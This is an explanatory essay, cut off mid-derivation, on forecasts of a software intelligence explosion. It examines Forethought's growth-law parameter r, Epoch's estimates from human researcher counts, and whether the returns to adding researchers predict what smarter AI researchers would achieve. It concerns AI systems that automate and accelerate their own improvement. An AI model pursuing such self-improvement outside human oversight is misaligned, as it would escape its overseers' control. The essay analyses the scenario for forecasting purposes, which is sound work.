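# Software intelligence explosion: can returns to adding human-level researchers predict what superhuman researchers would achieve?

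## How AI that improves AI software could speed itself up

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over the research that improves AI software, the improved software makes them better researchers, and progress accelerates even without additional computer chips. "Software" here means everything that improves AI other than more computing power: algorithms, training data, training methods, and the scaffolding of tools and prompts around a model. Forecasting such an explosion requires knowing how much progress extra research effort produces, and most of the data on that come from human researchers. Their number has grown for years, and we can compare that growth with the improvement in AI software over the same period. If the comparison shows how much doubling the number of human researchers speeds up progress, does that tell us how much one researcher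 far better than any human would add?

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion have mostly assumed that the returns to adding human-level researchers predict what superhuman researchers would achieve. They treat a better researcher as equal to some larger number of ordinary ones. This assumption is easy to miss because much of the argument works without it.

### From Good's machine to full automation

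In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual work could design better machines than humans can. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

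I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) treated it as an open question whether a gain in AI ability, put back into research, yields another gain at least as large. He compared this to a nuclear pile, in which each neutron leads on average to k further neutrons. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The first human-made pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes.

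The current version of the argument applies Good's loop only to software. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for starting with software. AI systems are rapidly getting better at AI research, and a company can put an improved system back to work almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. The paper's coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Holding hardware fixed also makes the argument harder to dismiss, because a shortage of new chips won't stop the loop if it can run on those a company already owns.

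The loop closes completely only when AI research is fully automated, meaning that AI can do every task in AI research and development. The research organisation Forethought calls systems that can do this ASARA, for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", and thinks of them as able to replace any remote worker at a leading AI company. Full automation requires more than automated programming. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "Automated Coder" milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could pass that point and still need people to decide which experiments are worth running. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI carried out 1% of the company's research and development by itself in March 2026 and 26% by August, with people supervising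 only at a high level.

Full automation would suddenly enlarge the research workforce. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the same chips can run a great many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer could already sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's models. Leading companies now employ thousands. But the first systems to match experts might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one second. In that case, as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) acknowledges, ten million copies would do only the work of a few thousand people.

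### A toy model

A larger workforce makes progress faster, but progress won't necessarily keep accelerating, because each improvement uses up an idea and the remaining ideas tend to be harder. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's Forethought report uses a deliberately crude model to show how these two effects compete. In the model, all research consists of writing papers, and every AI researcher always writes one paper a month. Papers improve only efficiency, meaning the number of AI researchers that the fixed stock of chips can run.

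At the start, the chips run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Doubling efficiency takes two papers, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. If ideas run out quickly, each doubling might need three times as many papers as the last, so the next would need 6 and the one after that 18. If ideas run out slowly, each doubling might need only 1.5 times as many.

| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, tripling each time | Months taken | Papers needed, growing 1.5 times | Months taken |
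|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

The workforce doubles each time, so the pace depends on how fast the number of papers needed for each doubling grows. If that number triples, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, and progress slows. If it also doubles, every doubling takes two months. If it grows by only half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The times then form the series 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + …, which converges to 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8, so any number of doublings fits within the first eight months.

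Infinite software progress in eight months is impossible. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), Chan and colleagues take a result like this as a sign that the equations have stopped describing reality, and they don't forecast that it will happen.

In this model, software improvements let each AI researcher run on less compute, so more of them can run at once, but they never get smarter. The model therefore shows that the loop can accelerate just by adding researchers of the same ability. It doesn't address what smarter researchers would add.

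### The growth law

Economists have a standard equation for technologies in which ideas get harder to find, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) applies it to AI software. With constants of proportionality left out of the second and third lines, it runs:

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

L is proportional to S

S is the level of software, and dS/dt is how fast it improves. The constant a only sets the units. R is the total research input, which combines L, the thinking that goes into research, with C, the computing power available for experiments. C stays fixed in this scenario, and how much that matters is a separate dispute. The exponent α measures how much research depends on thinking relative to experiments, so a 1% increase in L raises R by α percent.

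The other two exponents, λ and β, hold progress back. λ is the parallel penalty. Researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, and some steps have to wait for others, so doubling the research input less than doubles the pace. At Forethought's value of 0.6, it raises the pace by about 52%. β measures how quickly ideas are depleted. If β were zero, the same research effort would always improve software by the same percentage per year. At Forethought's value of 0.25, each doubling of software makes the percentage improvement from a given effort about 16% smaller.

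The third line, L proportional to S, applies once AI does the research. While people do it, research labour (L) grows only as fast as companies can hire. After automation, better software (S) means more research labour, which in turn improves the software further.

Finding out when the loop accelerates takes a few lines of algebra. Since C is fixed and L is proportional to S, R is proportional to S^α, and R^λ to S^(λα). Putting this into the first equation makes dS/dt proportional to S^(1 + λα − β). Dividing by S gives the growth rate of software, the percentage by which it improves per unit of time:

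growth rate is proportional to S^(λα − β)

If λα is larger than β, the exponent is positive, and the growth rate rises as software improves. If λα is smaller, it falls. The returns to software research, r, put the same condition into one number:

r = λα / β, and progress accelerates if r is above 1

The parameter r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the toy model, r is about 0.63 if the number of papers needed triples with each doubling of software, and about 1.7 if it grows by half. This parameter corresponds to Yudkowsky's k and has the same threshold of 1.

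r appeals to forecasters because they can estimate it before any AI does the research. In the same equations, if a human workforce grows at a steady rate, software eventually grows r times as fast as the workforce. r can therefore be estimated from the history of human research. Forethought does this, and its median guess after several adjustments is 1.2.

### How much difference r makes

Forethought's March 2025 report works through two values of r, assuming that software takes a month to double the first time. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the second takes about 41 days and the next three take 55, 74 and 100. This counts as a fizzle, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. With r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. In theory, infinitely many doublings would then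 take less than three months in total.

These figures leave out the parallel penalty and the drag from fixed experiment compute. The August 2025 paper from Forethought includes both, and in it each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p stands for λα. The 35% and 63% figures assume p = 1, but Forethought's median for p is 0.3. At that value, r = 0.7 makes each doubling only about 9% longer than the last. With r = 3, each doubling is about 13% shorter, so the infinite series ends after nearly eight months instead of under three. A lower p makes progress speed up or slow down less sharply, but which of the two happens depends only on r.

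At Forethought's central values (α = 0.5, λ = 0.6, β = 0.25), the acceleration is gentle. Each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last, so software would have to improve roughly a millionfold before the doubling time halved. Most of the speedup in the median case comes from the one-off jump when AI takes over the research, which Forethought estimates at a factor of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. In its model, r also falls by a fixed amount with every doubling, reaching zero at a limit on how good software can get, so progress eventually slows down.

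The basic equations have no term for the months a training run takes, or for research tasks that are hard to automate. Chan and colleagues list both among the factors that could slow the feedback loop. But when Forethought tested a version in which each new system needs retraining, the results barely changed.

### More copies, faster copies, smarter copies

Better software can enlarge the research workforce in different ways. A company that makes its model cheaper to run can run more copies, make each copy think faster, or use the gain to train a more capable model. Forethought gives the example of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI followed with a cheaper, faster version, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a more capable model, GPT-4. It observes that developers generally care more about making models more capable.

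The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence*. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) reproduces his definitions. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

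Speed, collective and quality superintelligence are good at different things. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, uses the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one person. It is hard to say what ten times the quality of mind would do, because it is not obvious how to multiply quality by ten. Bostrom thought any of the three forms could eventually build the other two. If so, a large enough group of human-level AIs would eventually build smarter ones, which supports the idea of a self-improvement loop, but we can't tell from this how long they would need.

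Forethought respects part of this distinction when it estimates the initial jump. It supposes that full automation replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. After the parallel penalty, the thirtyfold increase in number multiplies the pace of progress by only 2.8. The penalty doesn't apply to the thirtyfold increase in speed, which multiplies the pace by 5.5, for a combined factor of about 15. Making researchers faster therefore speeds up progress considerably more than increasing their number by the same multiple. The estimate includes no factor for smarter researchers, because Forethought assumes the AI systems are no more capable than the people they replace.

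In the growth law, L is a single quantity proportional to S, so it rises by the same amount whether better software yields more copies, faster copies or smarter ones. This works because Forethought counts software as having doubled either when the same chips can run twice as many copies, or when an improvement in ability speeds up progress as much as twice as many copies would. Forethought acknowledges that converting gains in ability this way requires speculative assumptions. It also estimates r from running efficiency alone and still gets a value of roughly 1 to 2. The claim that the loop could accelerate therefore does not depend on the conversion, although r exceeds 1 by less without it.

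But the definition assumes that some number of copies could match any improvement in ability. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that if research labour is one number, then enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If he is right, the problem is even greater for an AI that surpasses Radford by as much as Radford surpasses the students. Data from companies and universities that added researchers would still help estimate the value of more copies, but no number of copies could represent the smarter AI in the equation.

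## What counts of human researchers show about returns to research

Nobody has yet seen fully automated AI research, so forecasters estimate r from research done by people. The simplest method is to divide the rate at which a technology improved by the rate at which research effort grew. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of image-recognition software doubled about every 9 months, while the number of people publishing research on it doubled about every 13 months. Efficiency therefore doubled about 1.45 times for each doubling of researchers.

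Although r is defined by cumulative research effort, the number of active researchers can be used in place of that effort. When the workforce grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort eventually grows at the same rate.

### Moore's law

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested a common assumption in growth models, that a constant number of researchers can keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year. They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it, and measured it for computer chips, crop yields, medical treatments and individual firms. Research productivity fell in every case study and in more than 85% of the firms.

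Chips gave the clearest result. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows at a steady 35% a year. To measure the research effort behind this growth, Bloom and colleagues (2017, working-paper version) added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided the total by the average income of college-educated men to get the number of "effective" researchers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips improved no faster at the end of that period than at the start, so research productivity fell 18-fold.

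The size of the fall depends on how research spending is counted. It is 8-fold if each firm's research is weighted by its share of semiconductor patents. It is 352-fold for Intel and AMD alone, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

A fall of this size is compatible with an r well above 1, and so with a software intelligence explosion. Research productivity falls whenever ideas get harder to find (β above zero), but r stays above 1 as long as the technology grows faster than the research effort. Effective research effort on chips grew by 6.8% a year and transistor counts by 35%, which gives an r of about 5. The other ways of counting the spending give values from 2.6 to 7.3. For the US economy as a whole, r is about 0.27, since productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort by 5.15%.

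### Five estimates for software

Forecasters of AI progress rely most on estimates from the research institute Epoch AI. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted the growth law from the previous section, without its term for computing power, to five kinds of software. These include Boolean satisfiability solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true, and linear programming software, which finds the best solution to a problem with many linear constraints.

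| Software | Measured improvement | Measure of effort | r by division | r from the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.45 | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | Doubled every 11 months, 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.66 | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| Satisfiability solvers | Doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 4.17 | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
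| Linear programming | Doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.51 | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 55% a year, 2013–2024 | Tests run per day | 2.4 | 0.8 (standard error 0.15) |

The ranges in brackets run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Forethought starts from computer vision's figure of 1.4 and adjusts it down to 1.2.

For four of the five estimates, Erdil and colleagues had only a single average rate of improvement to compare with yearly counts of authors from a publication database. One rate can't determine several unknown parameters, so they used Bayesian statistics. They started with a deliberately vague assumption that r had a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.5, then updated it using that rate. The update narrowed the range a good deal, but it can't show whether the growth law fits these fields, and Erdil and colleagues call the results tentative.

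The highest estimate, 3.5 for satisfiability solvers, has an especially weak basis. Erdil and colleagues inferred its two-year doubling time from Moore's law, which has the same doubling time, and one sentence in another paper's abstract, according to which algorithms contributed at least as much to the progress as hardware.

Chess has much better data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, publish its playing strength over time, and Erdil and colleagues used these records to obtain 255 measurements of its efficiency. They measured effort by the number of tests completed per day on the project's testing platform, so their estimate describes returns to experiments more than returns to researchers.

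The chess data also show that simple division can badly overestimate r, since it gives 2.4, three times the fitted value of 0.8. Division assumes that efficiency is already growing at the pace research effort can sustain. With an r of 0.8, growth of 23% a year in testing would sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Stockfish improved by 55% a year, so on the fitted model it was still far from its long-run pace. Deep learning is also a young technology, and one average growth rate isn't enough to tell whether it too is far from its long-run pace. The chess data don't settle whether r is above 1 either, because the fitted value isn't significantly below 1.

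Estimating λ and β separately is harder still. US productivity and the number of US researchers both rose so steadily that their correlation is 0.974, so 67 years of data constrain the two exponents about as well as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues couldn't reject, at the usual level of significance, the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. If we assume it did have an effect, the data give a usable estimate of r, but not of λ and β separately, which determine how sharply progress speeds up or slows down.

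### How fast did the software improve?

Another estimate puts the doubling time for computer vision at 16 months rather than 9. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) at OpenAI tracked how much computing power it took to train a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, this had fallen 44-fold.

The two figures differ because they come from different methods. Epoch's comes from a statistical model that predicts performance from the resources used in training and attributes the remaining improvement to software. Erdil and colleagues consider neither approach fully satisfactory. A fixed target measures progress at only one level of performance on one benchmark, while a statistical model needs simplifying assumptions to reduce software quality to a single number. The choice of method greatly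 affects r. If the number of authors doubled every 13 months and software every 16, r would be about 0.8 instead of 1.45, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

Hernandez and Brown report a warning about selection bias from Katja Grace, who surveyed algorithmic progress in 2013 in areas including chess and satisfiability solvers. She advised treating estimates of progress as optimistic, because people notice the problems on which progress is fast, and problems with good measures of progress probably improve faster than others.

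Language models matter most for the forecast, and their rate of improvement is even less certain. Forethought settles on a doubling time of about 6 months, a compromise between two estimates. The estimate for training efficiency is 8 months, which leaves out improvements made after the initial training. The estimate for the cost of running a model is about 4 months, which includes the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. In a later survey for Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho, one of Erdil's coauthors, reports estimates with error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, or 1 to 5.6 doublings a year. Even if everyone agreed on the number of researchers, r could vary by a factor of 5.6 across that interval.

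One problem is that companies keep their best methods secret. Epoch AI's earlier model of language-model progress assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower than the model implied.

### Gains that depend on scale

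Another difficulty goes beyond imprecise data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) asked which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Epoch researchers had estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the period's main innovations and found that most made little difference. Together, the improvements that worked equally well at every model size produced less than a tenfold gain.

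The exception was the move from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with computing power. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch reduced the compute needed 352-fold. Better balancing model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributed another 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that they could reconstruct.

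So most of the measured gain came from two ideas whose benefits grew as developers bought more chips. Someone who trained only very small models throughout might have seen about 20-fold progress. That is 4.3 doublings instead of 11.7, from the same researchers and ideas, and would divide r by 2.7.

Estimates of r also depend on which older model the researcher picks as a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers with a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary Transformers. An estimate of r based on this series would therefore be positive with LSTMs as the baseline and zero with ordinary Transformers.

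This evidence has its own weakness, because the 352-fold figure is extrapolated from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Ho also points out in the Epoch AI survey that AI capabilities have kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, a trend that better data would explain more easily than scale.

If scale dependence is real, it matters a great deal to a feedback loop that runs on fixed hardware. The training compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year while researchers made the gains used to estimate r. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the usual formula, in which capability equals the quality of algorithms times training compute, is therefore wrong. In the extreme alternative it offers, better algorithms help only when there is enough training compute to exploit them. Automated researchers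 could then discover much better algorithms and see little benefit until their company had more chips. The real relationship is probably less extreme, but an r measured while computing power was growing quickly may be too high for a period when computing power stays constant.

Better data may have improved training efficiency more than better algorithms did. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of publicly known model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs 3.7 times. Together, the improvements raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, about 40% as many doublings as the threefold annual gain in Epoch's earlier estimate. Patel and Han expect that their experiments missed some gains that appear only in large models, and they didn't test synthetic data or training after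 the initial stage. A count of authors also leaves out much of the work behind better data, because data companies employ many people who write, label and filter training material but seldom publish papers.

### Counting researchers whose ability changes

Even among people who do publish, it is hard to decide whom to count. Erdil and colleagues give the example of chess, where the relevant researchers might be only those who build leading chess engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrower group usually grows faster, so counting only that group gives a lower estimate of r. Counting only people also leaves out the growing computing power available for experiments, so gains that more experiments made possible are attributed to researchers.

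The most important problem for estimating what better researchers are worth is that headcounts don't measure differences in ability. If a field expands by hiring people less able than those already in it, research effort in units of constant ability grows more slowly than the headcount. Dividing by headcount growth then underestimates r.

Bloom and colleagues believed they had corrected for this by measuring effort in dollars. Less talented researchers earn less and so add less to research spending. But Bloom and colleagues then divided spending by an average wage, and Ekerdt and Wu (2024) show in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that this step can undo the correction.

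If a field with 100 researchers who earn $100,000 each adds 100 people who are half as able and earn $50,000, its spending rises from $10 million to $15 million. Dividing that by the original wage gives the equivalent of 150 original researchers, which is correct. Dividing it by the new average wage of $75,000 gives 200, the plain headcount, which ignores the difference in ability. Bloom and colleagues divided by the average income of college-educated men, so their estimate has this problem to the extent that the average graduate's ability also fell. They concede in a footnote that it may have fallen as more people went to college. They got similar results when they used income per person for the whole economy instead.

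Ekerdt and Wu estimate how much the ability of American researchers changed between 1960 and 2017. Over that period the number of researchers grew more than sixfold, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. The data don't measure ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay, using a model in which people choose whether to go to college and whether to become researchers. One key piece of evidence is that people who leave research earn less than those who stay, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able than the average researcher.

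They conclude that average ability fell by 49%, mainly because college education expanded. The share of graduates who became researchers shrank, which offset a little of the decline.

Allowing for the decline in researchers' average ability makes predicted long-run economic growth 1.85 times higher. Long-run growth is proportional to r in these models, so r rises by the same factor. Ekerdt and Wu's data imply an r of about 0.56 for the US economy without the correction and about 1 with it. On this account, much of the apparent increase in the difficulty of finding ideas came from the decline in researchers' ability.

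An appendix to the 2026 version of Ekerdt and Wu's paper adds evidence that doesn't depend on pay. It compares two surveys that followed groups of young Americans, one from 1979 and one from 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later group had lower scores on a standard aptitude test than those in the earlier one, while other workers' scores showed no such drop. Similarly, inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s got about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustment for the year of the patent. But Ekerdt and Wu caution that newer inventors may have had less experience or more to learn before they could contribute, so the patent data don't isolate ability.

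A similar decline in average ability among AI researchers would raise the estimate of r only modestly. The decline may not have happened at all, because a field that pays very well can attract abler people even while it expands. The number of computer-vision authors doubled every 13 months, or about nine times in ten years. If their average ability halved over that period, that would cancel one of those doublings and raise r from 1.45 to about 1.6. Average ability would have had to fall roughly 24-fold to double r. The correction is much larger for the US economy because the number of researchers there doubled fewer than three times in 57 years.

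Every copy of an AI researcher is as good as the first. So if the average ability of human researchers declined as the field grew, estimates based on human headcounts somewhat understate what adding more copies would achieve.

Counts of human researchers are much less useful for predicting what smarter researchers would achieve. Ekerdt and Wu's correction assumes that ability can be added up, so a researcher with twice the ability counts as two researchers. Forecasters make the same conversion for AI, but Ekerdt and Wu apply it to people, whose abilities vary only within the human range, and they use pay to determine how many researchers each person counts as. How closely pay reflects differences in scientists' output is a separate empirical question.

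In all the data behind these estimates, the amount of research people did changed most. The number of effective researchers working on chips rose 18-fold, and the number of computer-vision authors rose several hundredfold. The largest change in ability that Ekerdt and Wu infer is the average halving over 57 years, entirely within the human range. No field in the data employed a researcher more capable than any human, so we couldn't use even a perfectly measured r to work out how many human researchers a superhuman one would be worth.

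## The case for converting better researchers into a larger number of researchers

In their August 2025 paper for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden think forecasters can quantify the effect of smarter AI researchers without having seen any. The feedback loop depends on how fast research proceeds, so a 25% speedup has the same effect on it whether the speedup comes from more copies of an AI or from better ones. They therefore measure a gain in ability by the number of extra copies that would speed up research as much.

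These "parallel equivalents" are a unit of measurement, much like horsepower. Using them to rate a better researcher doesn't require believing that enough human-level researchers could do the same work.

A forecast that leaves out gains in ability would probably be too low. In its March 2025 report, Forethought argued that if a company gains more from training a better model than from training the same one with less compute, an r based on efficiency alone understates the strength of the loop. It guessed that gains in ability might double r. Davidson and Houlden try to calculate the size of this effect.

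### What a smarter model is worth in copies

They start from Epoch AI's r of 1.4 for computer vision, which measures gains in training efficiency. To use it, they need to know how many doublings of copies a doubling of training efficiency is worth. Their rule is:

doublings of copies = N + 0.5

N stands for the gain in ability. A company that doubles its training efficiency can use its existing chips to train a model that would previously have needed twice the computing power. This better model gets more done per unit of computing power it runs on, and N is the number of times that output per unit doubles.

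The 0.5 comes from the compute needed to run the model. Developers who double their training compute usually make both the model and its training data about 1.4 times (√2) as large, and the larger model needs about 1.4 times as much compute to run. A company that gets the same improvement from better algorithms avoids this increase, so it can run 1.4 times as many copies as it otherwise could, which is half a doubling.

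Toy machine-learning experiments suggest that N + 0.5 is about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Forethought gives more weight to the experiments and settles on 2. On that estimate, doubling training efficiency is equivalent to quadrupling the number of copies.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden then adjust r for other differences between past research and a software intelligence explosion.

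| Step | Calculation | r |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | Starting value | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models smarter | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Models improve after their initial training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | Judgement, about × 0.75 | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Researchers use up easy ideas before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

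The factor of 1.45 covers methods such as fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding, which Epoch's figure leaves out. These methods can make a trained model more capable and sometimes faster. Forethought keeps the factor fairly small because they may soon stop helping if the underlying model stays the same.

The cut from 4 to 3 reflects that experiment compute would stop growing. Researchers have been able to run more experiments of any given size each year, and in this scenario they no longer could. But Forethought thinks the most important experiments are about as large as the training runs of leading models. Those runs have grown along with the supply of compute, so companies haven't been able to do more of them.

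Hardware growth has also helped because each time chips allowed larger models, researchers could look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy ideas. To correct for this, Forethought uses the gap between Epoch's estimate of a 9-month doubling time for computer vision and OpenAI's estimate of 16 months.

The last adjustment allows for progress between now and full automation. Forethought assumes that software is ten orders of magnitude from its limit, where r reaches zero, so r falls from 1.7 by 0.17 with each order of magnitude. Forethought expects about three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030, which lowers r by about 0.5.

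Each later step multiplies r by a fixed factor, including the last, which reduces it by 30%, so the final value of r is proportional to the multiplier for smarter models. If Forethought had used the 1.7 from the experiments, r would be almost exactly 1, the threshold for acceleration. With the 2.5 from human productivity, r would be 1.5. If doubling training efficiency were worth only one doubling of copies, r would be 0.6, and progress would slow down.

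Davidson and Houlden give r a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2. About 58% of that distribution lies above 1, so their estimate of about a 60% chance that progress will accelerate follows directly from centring the range on 1.2. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, cite newer estimates for three subfields of AI research, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

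### Leaving ability out

Forethought estimates an r of about 1 to 2 from running efficiency alone. This estimate needs no conversion, because halving the compute needed to run a model lets a company run twice as many copies. For image recognition, OpenAI found that the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. Running efficiency therefore doubled every 15 months, close to the 16 months for training efficiency.

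But this estimate leaves out the three downward adjustments that took the main estimate from 4 to 1.2, so the two aren't comparable. The adjustments apply just as much to running efficiency, because fixed hardware and used-up ideas would also make it harder to find models that need less compute to run. Cutting the range of 1 to 2 by the same proportion gives 0.3 to 0.6. On consistent assumptions, Forethought's central estimate is above 1 only because it gives so much weight to making researchers smarter.

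### The forecast

The simulation starts with a one-off jump in the pace of progress when AI takes over the research, by a factor of 8 in the median case. It cites five AI researchers, whose estimates of how much this would speed up AI progress imply about a tenfold speedup in software. When they estimated the separate sources of the gain, such as fewer bugs and better small-scale experiments, the total was a factor of 28.

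The AI systems at this point match only the average researcher at an AI company. Forethought expects that replacing them with AIs as good as the best human researcher would be worth much more than having 30 times as many average ones. Similarly, the AI Futures Project estimates a speedup of 5 times for an AI that matches the best human programmers and 417 times for one that matches the best human researchers.

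With every parameter at its median, software first doubles in about 11 days, compared with three months recently. The three-month figure already includes the multiplier for ability, since training efficiency alone doubles about every six months. Progress speeds up at first, but after eight doublings r drops below 1 and progress begins to slow. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year. At the recent rate of four doublings a year, that would take about six and a half years. Because software has supplied half of all recent AI progress, this equals a little over three years of total progress.

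Forethought runs the simulation many times with different parameter values and gets these probabilities:

| AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years of AI progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers, but they think progress could easily be three times as fast over a year, and possibly ten times. They rule out thirty times unless AI research finds a radically new approach.

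The chance of making ten years' progress in one year depends heavily on how much better software can get. Forethought estimates that it can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first fully automated systems. The first 2 to 6 of these would make AI training as efficient as human learning. Davidson and Houlden assume that training one of those first systems takes about 10^28 calculations, compared with 10^24 for a human lifetime.

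The other 4 to 10 orders of magnitude lie beyond the human brain, and the estimate for them relies on lists of possible improvements. For example, the brain learns from far less data than would suit a language model of its size. AI systems could also share what they have learned directly instead of through language. Davidson concedes that these guesses are especially shaky. When he raised the upper end from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, but the chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed.

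### Davidson's defence of the conversion

In a 2025 reply to a reader, Davidson accepted much of an objection that resembled Tadepalli's. He agreed that perhaps no number of average researchers could match one supergenius. He also expects smarter AI to drive much, and probably most, of the progress in an intelligence explosion, because companies will already have so many copies of their AI.

Davidson asks how many average people would speed up research as much as a small improvement in ability, rather than how many would equal a genius. Data on ordinary researchers can help answer his question. He then assumes that further improvements of the same size have the same effect.

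In his example, progress becomes 1.5 times as fast if researchers become one standard deviation (SD) more able or if their number triples. Each further SD of ability multiplies the pace by another 1.5.

| Gain in ability | Parallel equivalents | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 3 | 1.5 times |
| 2 SD | 9 | 2.3 times |
| 3 SD | 27 | 3.4 times |
| 4 SD | 81 | 5.1 times |
| 5 SD | 243 | 7.6 times |
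| 5.7 SD | about 510 | 10 times |

At a 1.5-fold speedup per SD of ability, a tenfold speedup takes log 10 / log 1.5, or about 5.7 SD. If each SD is equivalent to tripling the number of researchers, 5.7 SD is equivalent to multiplying it by 3^5.7, or about 510. Davidson's forecast requires that researchers 5.7 SD more able would make progress ten times as fast, which could be true even though hiring 510 times as many ordinary researchers might never achieve that speedup.

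He says the model makes two unrealistic assumptions that he hopes will roughly cancel out. It counts greater ability as extra copies, and it treats extra copies as equally helpful however many there already are. The second assumption is absurd for real copies, but it may be reasonable if most of the "copies" stand for greater ability and greater ability keeps helping.

Some algebra shows when the two cancel exactly. Suppose each SD of ability multiplies the pace of progress by g, and multiplying the number of copies by m multiplies the pace by m^p. Then:

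one SD is worth g^(1/p) copies

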